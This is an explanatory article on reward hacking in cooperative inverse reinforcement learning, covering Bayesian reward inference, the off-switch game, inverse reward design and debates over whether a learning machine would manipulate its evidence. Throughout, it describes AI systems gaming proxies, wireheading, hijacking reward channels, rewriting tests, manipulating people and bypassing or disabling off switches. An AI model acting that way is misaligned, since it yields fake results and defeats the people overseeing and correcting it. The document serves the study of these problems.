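# Reward hacking in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and whether learning human intentions avoids it

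## Reward hacking and the cooperative learning game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine has to work out the goal from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue what people actually want. Part of the difficulty is reward hacking, in which a machine built to maximise some measure of success finds a way to score well that nobody intended.

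Researchers disagree about whether CIRL eliminates reward hacking. Supporters hold that a machine has no score to cheat if it treats its goal as unknown and looks to the person for evidence about it. Critics reply that such a machine can instead exploit the process of inferring the goal. Others would also model the beliefs, biases, mental processes and intentions that produce human choices. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the model, so this section describes those first.

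### Rewards, proxies and hacking

A reward function assigns each situation or action a number that measures how good it is for the person served. In reinforcement learning, a machine searches for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward over time. Nobody knows how to write down the true reward function for any complex task, so designers use a proxy reward, a stand-in that they can write down, measure or learn.

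The textbook example of reward hacking is a vacuum-cleaning robot. In a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that if you measure success by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues retell a later version in which the robot repeatedly dumps out the same dirt and cleans it up. The owner wants a clean floor, but the amount of dirt collected is easier to measure than the cleanliness of the floor, and the robot exploits the difference between the two.

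*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Suppose a robot can clean any of three rooms, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, while the true rewards are 1 and 2, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot sticks to fixed lists of rooms. It becomes hackable if the robot can randomise, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic on half of all days above cleaning the kitchen every day, although the owner prefers the second. The paper proves that, over all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable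 only if one of the two reward functions is constant or both rank every policy identically.

This is a strict standard, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if no training process would find the bad policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser standard in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They start from a reference policy under which proxy and true reward correlate, and call it hacking only if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For most purposes, it is enough to define reward hacking informally as scoring well on a proxy or an inferred reward while doing badly on the true one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists examples from today's large models, including padded and flattering answers that score well with a learned reward model, and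 coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

Reward hacking can also occur when something other than the proxy is at fault. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes four failures. In a boat-racing game, a trained agent circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. A house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. An intelligent agent hijacks the channel that carries its reward. A CIRL agent systematically misinterprets its supervisor's action in a certain state as a wish to stay there, and so greatly overestimates the state's value.

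The boat had a bad proxy, while the shower and the hijacked channel are cases of wireheading, in which the system reaches a state where its reward information is false and stays there. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares this to rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, which pressed the button so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) limits the term to interference with how a reward is computed or observed. A wider sense also covers a system that reaches a false reading by accident and then stays with it. This sense fits the dispute over CIRL better because it includes cases where the system misreads its supervisor.

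In that case there is no reward signal to cheat. The error lies in the inference from behaviour to reward, and a capable machine might exploit that inference by acting so that human behaviour seems to support a false reward that is easier to satisfy. For example, a kitchen robot might let the fresh vegetables run out because serving ready meals is easier than cooking. The owner then eats ready meals all week, and the robot raises its estimate of how much the owner likes them, even though nobody has tampered with a sensor or a score. Whether a CIRL machine would ever have a motive to do this depends on how the inference works.

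### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour assumed to be roughly good at pursuing it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. But people make mistakes, and many different reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. Ramachandran and Amir addressed both problems in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) by keeping a probability for every candidate reward function and treating each human action as evidence.

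The reward parameter θ is the hidden quantity that determines the true reward function, and P(θ) is the machine's probability distribution over θ before it has seen anything. To learn from an action, the machine also needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given θ behaves. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a person in situation s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a; θ)). Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. Better actions are therefore more likely, and errors become rarer as the difference in value grows. The parameter β measures how reliable the person is. Choices are random when β = 0, and as β increases the person comes to choose the best action nearly every time.

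The formula is an old one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies it with the multinomial logit model of choice and, for pairs of options, with the Bradley–Terry model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) carries it over to other kinds of human feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options. Bayes' rule then turns an observed action into a new belief:

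P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) · exp(βQ(s, a; θ))

Strictly, the exponential must be divided by its sum over all the person's available actions so that the probabilities add up to one. Leaving out this division is safe only when the sum is the same for every θ.

For example, someone makes either coffee or tea each morning. A coffee lover values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, and a tea lover has the values reversed. The machine starts at even odds with β = 1, and sees coffee. The exponential is e¹ ≈ 2.72 for the coffee lover and e⁰ = 1 for the tea lover. The sum over both drinks is 3.72 in either case and cancels, so the probability that the person is a coffee lover rises from 0.5 to 2.72/3.72, about 0.73. A second coffee raises it to 0.88, and tea after that lowers it back to 0.73. The effect of the same evidence depends on β, the machine's assumption about the person. With β = 5, the first coffee alone would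 have raised the probability above 0.99, and with β = 0 no number of coffees would have changed it.

The sum matters once we add a third candidate, a person who values both drinks at 1. The short form scores this candidate the same as the coffee lover for making coffee, since the exponential is 2.72 for both. But a person who likes both drinks equally makes coffee only half the time, so the correct likelihoods are 0.73 for the coffee lover, 0.5 for the person who likes both and 0.27 for the tea lover.

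Once no more evidence is coming, acting on the belief is simple. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for the mean of the candidate reward functions also has the best average result over all of them. This is because a fixed policy's expected total is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging the rewards first gives the same result as averaging the totals afterwards.

### The game

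Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use coffee-making to illustrate two flaws in plain IRL as a way to build a helpful machine. First, a robot that watches someone head for the coffee pot every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it should not adopt getting coffee for itself as a goal. Making the person's reward the robot's fixed objective easily fixes this. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the robot passively watches an expert do the task, which is a poor way to teach it. Someone who wanted the robot to take over would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot would ask what the buttons do. The standard framework doesn't accommodate this teaching because it isn't an efficient way to make coffee.

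CIRL makes room for it by turning the situation into a game with two players, a human and a machine. The definition has these parts:

- a set of world states, which both players see;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the machine;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, with a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
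- a prior probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ. Only the human observes θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

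In CIRL, the machine's policy takes past states and actions as inputs but not past rewards, so the machine does not observe the reward it earns. That reward is the person's true reward, not an estimate of it. For this reason, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which develops a different remedy, counts assistance games among the approaches that can reduce reward hacking. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as a formalisation of one class of assistance games, in which an AI system acts on a person's behalf towards a shared goal. Both players in CIRL see the whole state, and partially observed versions raise additional difficulties.

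Games in which the players hold different private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player must track what the other may have seen and what the other believes in turn. CIRL avoids most of this difficulty because the only private fact is θ, which the human learns at the start, and both players observe everything that happens afterwards.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the machine does not know which. An imaginary coordinator sees all the public events but not θ, the human's preference. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the human a small lookup table ("if you want a sandwich, prepare bread; if you want soup, prepare tomatoes"). The human follows the table, and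 the resulting action is evidence about θ. The coordinator therefore faces a problem with a single decision-maker and one hidden fact, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It is a classic result that the best decision in a POMDP depends on the past only through the current belief about what is hidden, so some optimal pair of policies uses only the present state and the machine's belief about θ.

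The reduction makes the game easier, but it is still hard to solve. With four possible moves for each cook and two recipes, the coordinator chooses among 16 tables and 4 machine actions, or 64 combinations. With ten recipes there are over four million. Malik and colleagues noticed that because the human knows everything, the algorithm can compute the human's best response directly and search only the machine's four actions. Their method also allows the human to be Boltzmann-rational, whereas the original assumed perfect rationality.

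How the robot updates its belief about θ after a human action depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done had θ been different. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this a distinctive feature of assistance games. If the human would start with meat whichever recipe they wanted, the robot learns nothing about the recipe from seeing them prepare meat.

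### Paperclips and staples

In the worked example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a machine make office supplies, and each moves once. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Every value of θ is equally likely before the human moves. The human goes first and makes (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), where the first number counts paperclips and the second counts staples. The machine sees this and then makes (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0).

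Suppose the machine assumes the human is an expert, who simply picks the most valuable pair of items. An expert makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, two paperclips whenever it is above 0.5, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. If the machine sees (0, 2), it infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and, by the result on averages, acts as if θ were the mean, 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5, the mixed batch 50 and ninety paperclips 22.5, so it makes staples. If it sees (1, 1), it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes the mixed batch, which is worth 50, compared with 45 for either alternative.

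Now take the human's side. Each opening move brings a predictable reply, so the human is really choosing among three totals:

| Human makes | Machine replies | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, 90) | 92(1 − θ) |
| (1, 1) | (50, 50) | 51 |
| (2, 0) | (90, 0) | 92θ |

The mixed pair beats two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). Between those values the best teacher makes one of each, even though an expert would almost never do so. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and the mixed pair is worth 1. By giving up 0.02, the human gets the machine to make a batch worth 50 instead of one worth 45.9.

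The arrangement is stable because making ninety staples is still the machine's best reply to (0, 2) after it learns that the human teaches in this way. The machine then takes (0, 2) to mean that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22 instead of 0.25. If the human chose (0, 2) only when θ was below 1/3, the mean would be 1/6. The machine's estimate of θ therefore depends on which policy it attributes to the human, although in this game the difference doesn't change what the machine does.

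The example proves that expert behaviour is not always the best response to a machine that expects it. The gain here is small, lifting the average total over all values of θ from 69 to about 69.3, but it can be much larger. In simulations on a grid, one program steered a robot as a demonstration and another inferred the reward from the robot's movements. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the learner's regret, the reward it lost by not knowing θ, fell from 11.3 with expert demonstrations to 0.2 with instructive ones when the reward had three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it had ten. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the learner little about the rest of the map, whereas the instructive demonstrator visited both good areas. The demonstrators were algorithms that knew how the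 learner would interpret them, so the figures show the benefit of good teaching but don't measure how well people teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to drift towards such teaching, and they point out that people then have an incentive to violate the assumption of expert behaviour that the machine uses to interpret them.

### What the model takes for granted

An optimal pair of policies is the best that human and machine could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players in this way is infeasible in reality. Without that coordination, the losses can be large. Hadfield-Menell constructs a game in which the human gives a demonstration in a place with two equally good routes and no way to show a liking or dislike for lava. If the players have agreed that one route means "lava is fine"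 and the other means "avoid lava", the machine later does the right thing. Without an agreement, it guesses. If the players assume opposite meanings for the routes, the machine gets lava wrong every time, even though either set of meanings would be optimal if both used it.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game in which a human and an assistant learn separately over many rounds. They give a learning algorithm for each player, and together the two algorithms secure, in the long run, at least a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. This approach removes the need to compute both policies centrally, but the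 human still has to follow a prescribed algorithm, and the assistant sees the reward after every round, which the machine in the 2016 game never does.

The remaining assumptions are that the human knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. People often find out what they like by trying things, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a human whose own estimate of the reward is wrong at first and converges on the truth, at a rate that has to be assumed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ differ from round to round, but they fix the whole sequence before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect what the human will want next. They prove that without this restriction, there are fundamental limits to how well any assistant can learn to help.

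## The case that a cooperative learner has no reason to hack

A machine hacks its reward when doing so raises whatever it maximises. In CIRL the machine maximises the person's true reward, and since it never observes that reward, it has no reward signal to falsify. This is the starting point of the defence of CIRL, which Russell and Hadfield-Menell have made in papers. Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, who both work on AI alignment, added an important part of it in an online exchange in 2016.

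Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sums up the approach in three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its information about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. Russell contrasts this with the "standard model" of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. Under that model, an algorithm that selects posts to maximise clicks can learn to manipulate users so that their clicking becomes more predictable. Russell's machine can still fail the person through ignorance, but unlike an employee, it has no interests of its own and so no rival goal to serve by cheating.

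### Evidence instead of a score

Suppose a cleaning robot has a button that its owner presses when pleased. A reinforcement learner that earns a point for every press does best by taping the button down, if it can. Everitt and Hutter (2016) regard this as a general flaw of reinforcement learning in highly intelligent agents, which have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor.

A CIRL robot gets no reward from a button press itself. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that its owner likes having the shoes by the door put away. The owner presses the button 90% of the time after a change they like and 20% of the time after one they dislike. If the robot moves the shoes and the owner presses the button, the probability that the owner likes the change rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If the robot has taped the button down, the probability stays at 0.5, because the button reads as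 pressed whether or not the owner likes the change. Taping the button gains the robot nothing and removes a source of information it could have used later.

This works only if the robot already knows that a press is a response to the state of the room. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an agent that has to figure this out can go wrong. If people send such an agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent has received was also a reward being sent. The agent then has an incentive to take over the sending. In CIRL, the designers have to use the human model and the prior over θ to rule out this interpretation.

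Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that uses the reward signal to learn a utility function instead of maximising the signal. They still add a constraint on the agent's actions, defined in terms of its beliefs, to remove the incentive to wirehead. The incentive therefore depends on how the agent evaluates plans that will change its own future beliefs, as well as on whether it treats the signal as evidence.

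### Planning with future evidence in mind

Christiano gives an example of this in a post on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment. A robot has to deliver a parcel and assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting it at home and 40% to the office. Delivering to the right address is worth 1 and to the wrong one 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user will correct the robot if they see it going the wrong way.

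A simple learner finds the reward function that best explains the evidence so far and maximises that. Its current best guess is "home", so by its own reckoning a correction that sends it to the office is a loss. A robot that treats the user's wishes as an unknown fact gets the opposite result:

| Plan | Value by the current best guess | Value when the user's wish is an unknown fact |
|---|---|---|
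| Avoid the user and deliver to the home | 1 | 0.6 |
| Pass the user and follow any correction | 0.6 | 1 |

The simple learner would accept a loss of up to 0.4 to avoid the user, whereas the other robot would accept the same loss to find them. Christiano's fix gives the robot a single probability distribution over both what it will observe and what the user wants. The robot then scores each plan by the utility it expects after all its observations, including future ones, so what is valuable becomes an ordinary empirical question. He also describes another fix, in which the robot learns that users disapprove of being avoided, just as it learns their other preferences.

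Russell makes the same point more generally. Ramachandran and Amir's shortcut of maximising the average reward fails when more evidence could still arrive, and in an assistance game evidence keeps arriving as long as the person is there to provide it.

### Preferences that come before the machine

A robot that plans with future evidence in mind might still try to choose which evidence it gets. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Stuart Armstrong argued that a CIRL agent able to predict and manipulate people would force them to confirm whichever reward was easiest to maximise. Christiano and Taylor replied in the comments.

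Christiano's reply depends on the order of causes. In the usual model, θ is settled before the machine does anything, and it is one of the causes of what the person later says and does. Let *a* be the machine's action and *o* the person's response. Before acting, the machine can work out what it will believe about θ after each possible response, and average over the responses:

Σ P(o | a) · P(θ | o, a) = P(θ | a) = P(θ)

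The first equality is a law of probability, so it holds for any consistent Bayesian agent. The second holds because the machine's action can't affect a θ that was settled earlier. Whatever the machine plans to do, its expected future belief equals its present belief. Statisticians call a sequence of beliefs with this property a martingale. The machine can choose actions that reveal more or less about θ, but it can't expect any action to move its belief in a direction chosen in advance.

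Christiano's side would reply to the example of the kitchen robot that lets the vegetables run out that, if the robot has the right human model, it expects the owner to eat ready meals all week whether they like them or not, since there is nothing else in the house. The robot therefore learns nothing about the owner's tastes from seeing this happen, and the owner may have had a worse week.

Christiano went further and argued that manipulation wouldn't appear even if the human model were badly wrong. Suppose the designers specify that people are perfectly reliable, so that anyone who says they like death really does, and the machine could easily make someone say it. If the machine would believe the statement, its model must leave out the influence of its own actions on what people say, so it has no reason to try to elicit the statement. Christiano wrote that he "literally cannot construct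 any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior". He allowed that manipulation could appear if designers wrote a rule for updating on what people say without modelling why they say it, or if they specified that the machine's actions help to determine what people want. He didn't expect anyone to do either.

In Taylor's numerical example, a machine assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. The drug is worth 5 to a person who likes it and −5 to one who doesn't, and going without is worth 0. The machine can give the drug or withhold it, and the person will then say whether they like it. Under the human model, this report is 80% reliable in either case.

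Giving the drug is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so withholding it is better by 1. Only a more informative report could reverse this, and the report is equally informative with or without the drug. In both cases, the machine assigns probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 to the answer "I like it". That answer would raise the probability of liking from 0.40 to 0.32/0.44, about 0.73, and the opposite answer would lower it to 0.08/0.56, about 0.14. Weighted by the probability of each answer, these average 0.40.

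If the machine could decide again after the report, it would give the drug only after "I like it". This adds 0.32 × 5 − 0.12 × 5 = 1 to the value of either opening move, so withholding the drug and asking is worth 1 in total, and giving the drug first and then asking is worth 0.

Taylor acknowledged that the machine is wrong about the world here. It predicts that someone given heroin will probably still say they don't like it, but a real person might well ask for more. If someone else had given them the drug, the machine would treat the request as sincere and raise its estimate to 0.73. The calculation therefore shows that the machine has no incentive to create false evidence, but false evidence from elsewhere can still mislead it. This happens to the CIRL agent of Everitt and colleagues, which misreads its supervisor's action as a wish to stay put.

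Taylor also worked out what kind of agent would show the behaviour that worried Armstrong. It would need two inconsistent models of the person, one that correctly predicts that a drugged person will ask for more and another that treats the request as an 80% reliable report. Such an agent would predict both the request and its own estimate of 0.73, and so would value giving the drug at 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3. Taylor said this design did not match the IRL and CIRL literature and knew of nobody who had recommended it. Christiano asked why anyone would interpret people with one model and plan with another. Armstrong denied having this agent in mind.

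### The off switch

The house robot that wireheads in the shower is a lasting problem only if nobody can remove it from the shower, so it matters whether a robot would let its owner switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this with a very small game. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. A rational human presses the switch exactly when U is negative, so the robot compares three values:

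- acting at once: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the robot learns the sign of U from the human's decision.

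For example, suppose a robot proposes to throw out a pile of old letters. It estimates a 70% chance that they are junk, in which case throwing them out is worth 10, and a 30% chance that they matter to the owner, in which case throwing them out is worth −20.

| Robot's choice | Letters are junk (70%) | Letters matter (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out now | 10 | −20 | 1 |
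| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting beats the next best choice by 6, the expected loss that the owner prevents (0.3 × 20). The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99% junk, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. At 100%, they are worth the same.

The result depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If a coin toss decided whether the robot went ahead, waiting would be worth 0.5, and the robot would do better to throw out the letters immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use lightning as their example of a random shutdown. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to make an agent accept shutdown by modifying its utility function, but could at best make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell attributes the difference to their assumption that the agent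 can't learn anything more about utility, which means it learns nothing when the switch is pressed.

People also make mistakes. If the owner of the letters gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7 in the 70% case, which still easily beats 1. In the 99% case it is worth about 8.9, less than the 9.7 from acting at once, so the robot bypasses the owner. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives the advantage of waiting as

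Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices closely track the value of the action. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the overrides were random. The authors think a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should clearly not defer to the toddler by offering an off switch.

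Designers could try to guarantee deference by making the robot very uncertain, but this can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the approach in a simulated version of the game where the robot also gets a noisy reading of the customer's preference. The value to the customer was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Adding more uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but reduced that value, and the loss grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

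In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues recast the game more formally, letting chance decide both whether the robot is uncertain and whether the human is rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the irrational human in that version unrealistically tries to minimise their own utility, and that the robot doesn't learn any preferences. In their more formal version, the robot learns the human's utilities from choices between options that the human sends it. They prove that the robot always stays under supervision if the human is rational. If the human is rational only within cognitive limits, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants. In the variants they study, the human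 also has no incentive to lie to the robot.

All of this assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers will keep writing reward functions because they are a compact way to tell a machine a lot about a task. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the machine treat a written reward as another piece of human behaviour to interpret. The designer wrote the reward with certain training environments in mind, so it is evidence of what they wanted in those environments but provides little evidence about situations they never considered.

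In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps taken on grass. Let w be the true weights and v the weights that the designer wrote. Let φ(v) be the average feature totals that a robot produces in the training environment when it follows v. The product w · φ(v) is then the true value of the behaviour that v brings about in training. The paper assumes that a designer is more likely to write weights that do well by this measure:

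P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · w · φ(v))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with the choice of a reward function in place of a choice of drink. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ(v)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the exponential over all the weights the designer could have written. This sum is expensive because each term requires solving a planning problem. The authors approximate it, either by sampling some of the alternatives or by having the robot pretend that it watched someone demonstrate the behaviour that v produces in training, and then running ordinary IRL.

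Suppose the training environment contains no lava. Then every φ(v) has a zero for lava, and the true weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), so reading the designer's reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. If the designer wrote a 0 for lava, or forgot to mention it, the robot doesn't conclude that lava is harmless.

The experiments took place in a simulated grid called Lavaland, where a robot had to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and the researchers counted how often the robot entered lava. In the simpler versions, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, and one of these versions modelled reward hacking directly. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as the target and the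 other read it as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava. Inverse reward design accounted for the fact that weights on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so a robot using it went to a target that both sensors identified.

In the harder versions, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, with no indicator for lava. The intended reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version fitted these values to the raw numbers by linear regression on 1,000 examples of the three known terrains, and another first classified each cell as one of the three. Inverse reward design avoided lava much better than literal optimisation in the simpler versions and in the regression version. Every method did worse with the classifier, partly because it was quite likely to classify a lava cell as a target. The designer was always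 a program, so the experiments didn't test whether real designers make the kinds of errors the model assumes.

A robot that knows the value of lava is uncertain may still cross it. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and a shortcut across it saves time worth 2. Crossing has an expected value of 2 and going round has an expected value of 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses. The robots in the experiment were risk-averse. They sampled possible weights and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. In the example, crossing is worth −8 in the worst case, so a risk-averse robot goes round. Hadfield-Menell told Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, that maximising the expectation would in practice differ little from following the written reward, since for all the robot knows lava might be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold.

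This caution is an addition to CIRL, whose players maximise expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that a risk-averse robot also avoids good things it hasn't seen before, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect asking the designer to be the key to using this kind of uncertainty well. In the example, a robot that could ask first would cross only if lava was good, so its expected reward would be 0.5 × 12 = 6. Asking then has a higher expected reward than crossing or going round, so the robot would choose to ask even without any special aversion to risk.

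### Shared assumptions

Each of these arguments relies on the robot having an accurate enough model of the human. The robot with the button must correctly estimate how often its owner presses it when pleased. The robot with the letters must do the same for how often its owner is mistaken, and the Lavaland robot for how good its designer is at writing rewards. Christiano defended the logic of the approach but doubted that anyone could build such a model. In the 2016 exchange, he told Armstrong that this difficulty would be a much more direct criticism of IRL than the charge of manipulation.

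The true reward must also be among the possibilities the machine considers. Russell includes this kind of condition in the basic guarantee for assistance games, which is that the robot has non-negative value to the person under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. Evidence can correct a prior that gives the true reward too little probability, but not one that gives it zero. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that the true reward is usually left out because a feature is missing. Facebook's systems, for example, measure how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. He also described assistance games as primarily an analytical tool. He didn't think that building current systems to solve such games would meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because the available inference methods couldn't track the uncertainty that matters.

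Finally, what the person wants must not depend on what the machine does. CIRL guarantees this by drawing θ before the first move, and Christiano's equation does not hold without this condition. Russell lists the plasticity of human preferences as an important open problem for the approach, including how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

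## The case that a cooperative learner can exploit its own evidence

Critics of CIRL test it by building small games in which one of its assumptions fails and working out what the machine does. In one, a robot settles in a room where its owner doesn't want it, because it interprets every sign there as approval. In another, a machine withholds a hint from someone who needs it and concludes that they never wanted the answer. But hiding information can also help the person, so each game has to be judged by what the person gains or loses.

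### A misread action

CIRL assumes that the machine sees the person's actions correctly. Tom Everitt (2017) dropped this assumption in *CIRL Wireheading* to answer people who argued that a machine would avoid wireheading if it used its observations only as evidence.

His example has two states; picture them as a kitchen and a bathroom. The robot can go to either room, or it can let the person steer with two buttons, "kitchen" and "bathroom". While the robot is in the kitchen, both buttons leave it there, so it learns nothing about the bathroom from the person's choice. In the bathroom, steam distorts the signal. The person wants the robot in the kitchen and presses "kitchen", but the robot registers "bathroom". It assumes it sees correctly unless it has evidence to the contrary, so it concludes the person likes it in the bathroom. Once it has finished learning, it goes to the bathroom and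 stays there.

The robot might be expected to notice that the "bathroom" button keeps sending it to the kitchen. In their paper on corrupted reward channels, Everitt and colleagues close this gap by making the buttons unreliable to an unknown degree. The robot is then left with two explanations of what happens in the bathroom:

| | Person prefers the kitchen | Person prefers the bathroom |
|---|---|---|
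| Robot's view in the bathroom | distorted | accurate |
| Button the person presses | "kitchen" | "bathroom" |
| Button the robot registers | "bathroom" | "bathroom" |
| Chance that the robot leaves | 50% | 50% |

Both explanations predict exactly the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged. If the robot initially gave the distorted view a probability of 10%, that probability will still be 10% after a thousand button presses, and the robot will still choose the bathroom.

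This robot never had a motive to deceive itself. It considered the true explanation and gave it a reasonable weight. If distortion really is that rare, staying in the bathroom is the right decision in nine out of ten such cases. Christiano's equation also holds, since the robot's belief never changes. The example therefore refutes the claim that a CIRL machine can't end up wireheading, but not the claim that it has no incentive to falsify its evidence. In a later paper, Everitt and colleagues describe design principles that stop reward tampering from becoming an instrumental goal, meaning one an agent pursues as a means to its other ends. Those principles would not help here, because the robot isn't trying to tamper with anything.

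One commenter on Everitt's post pointed out that the robot can move from the kitchen to the bathroom but the person can't send it there, and asked what would happen if both had the same actions. Everitt replied that the problem doesn't depend on the robot being able to make this move. The robot could end up in the bathroom by chance, and the problem would remain as long as it could then insist on staying and nothing the person did in the kitchen revealed anything about the bathroom. Giving the person a working "bathroom" button in the kitchen would help, because the robot would clearly see each time they chose not to press it.

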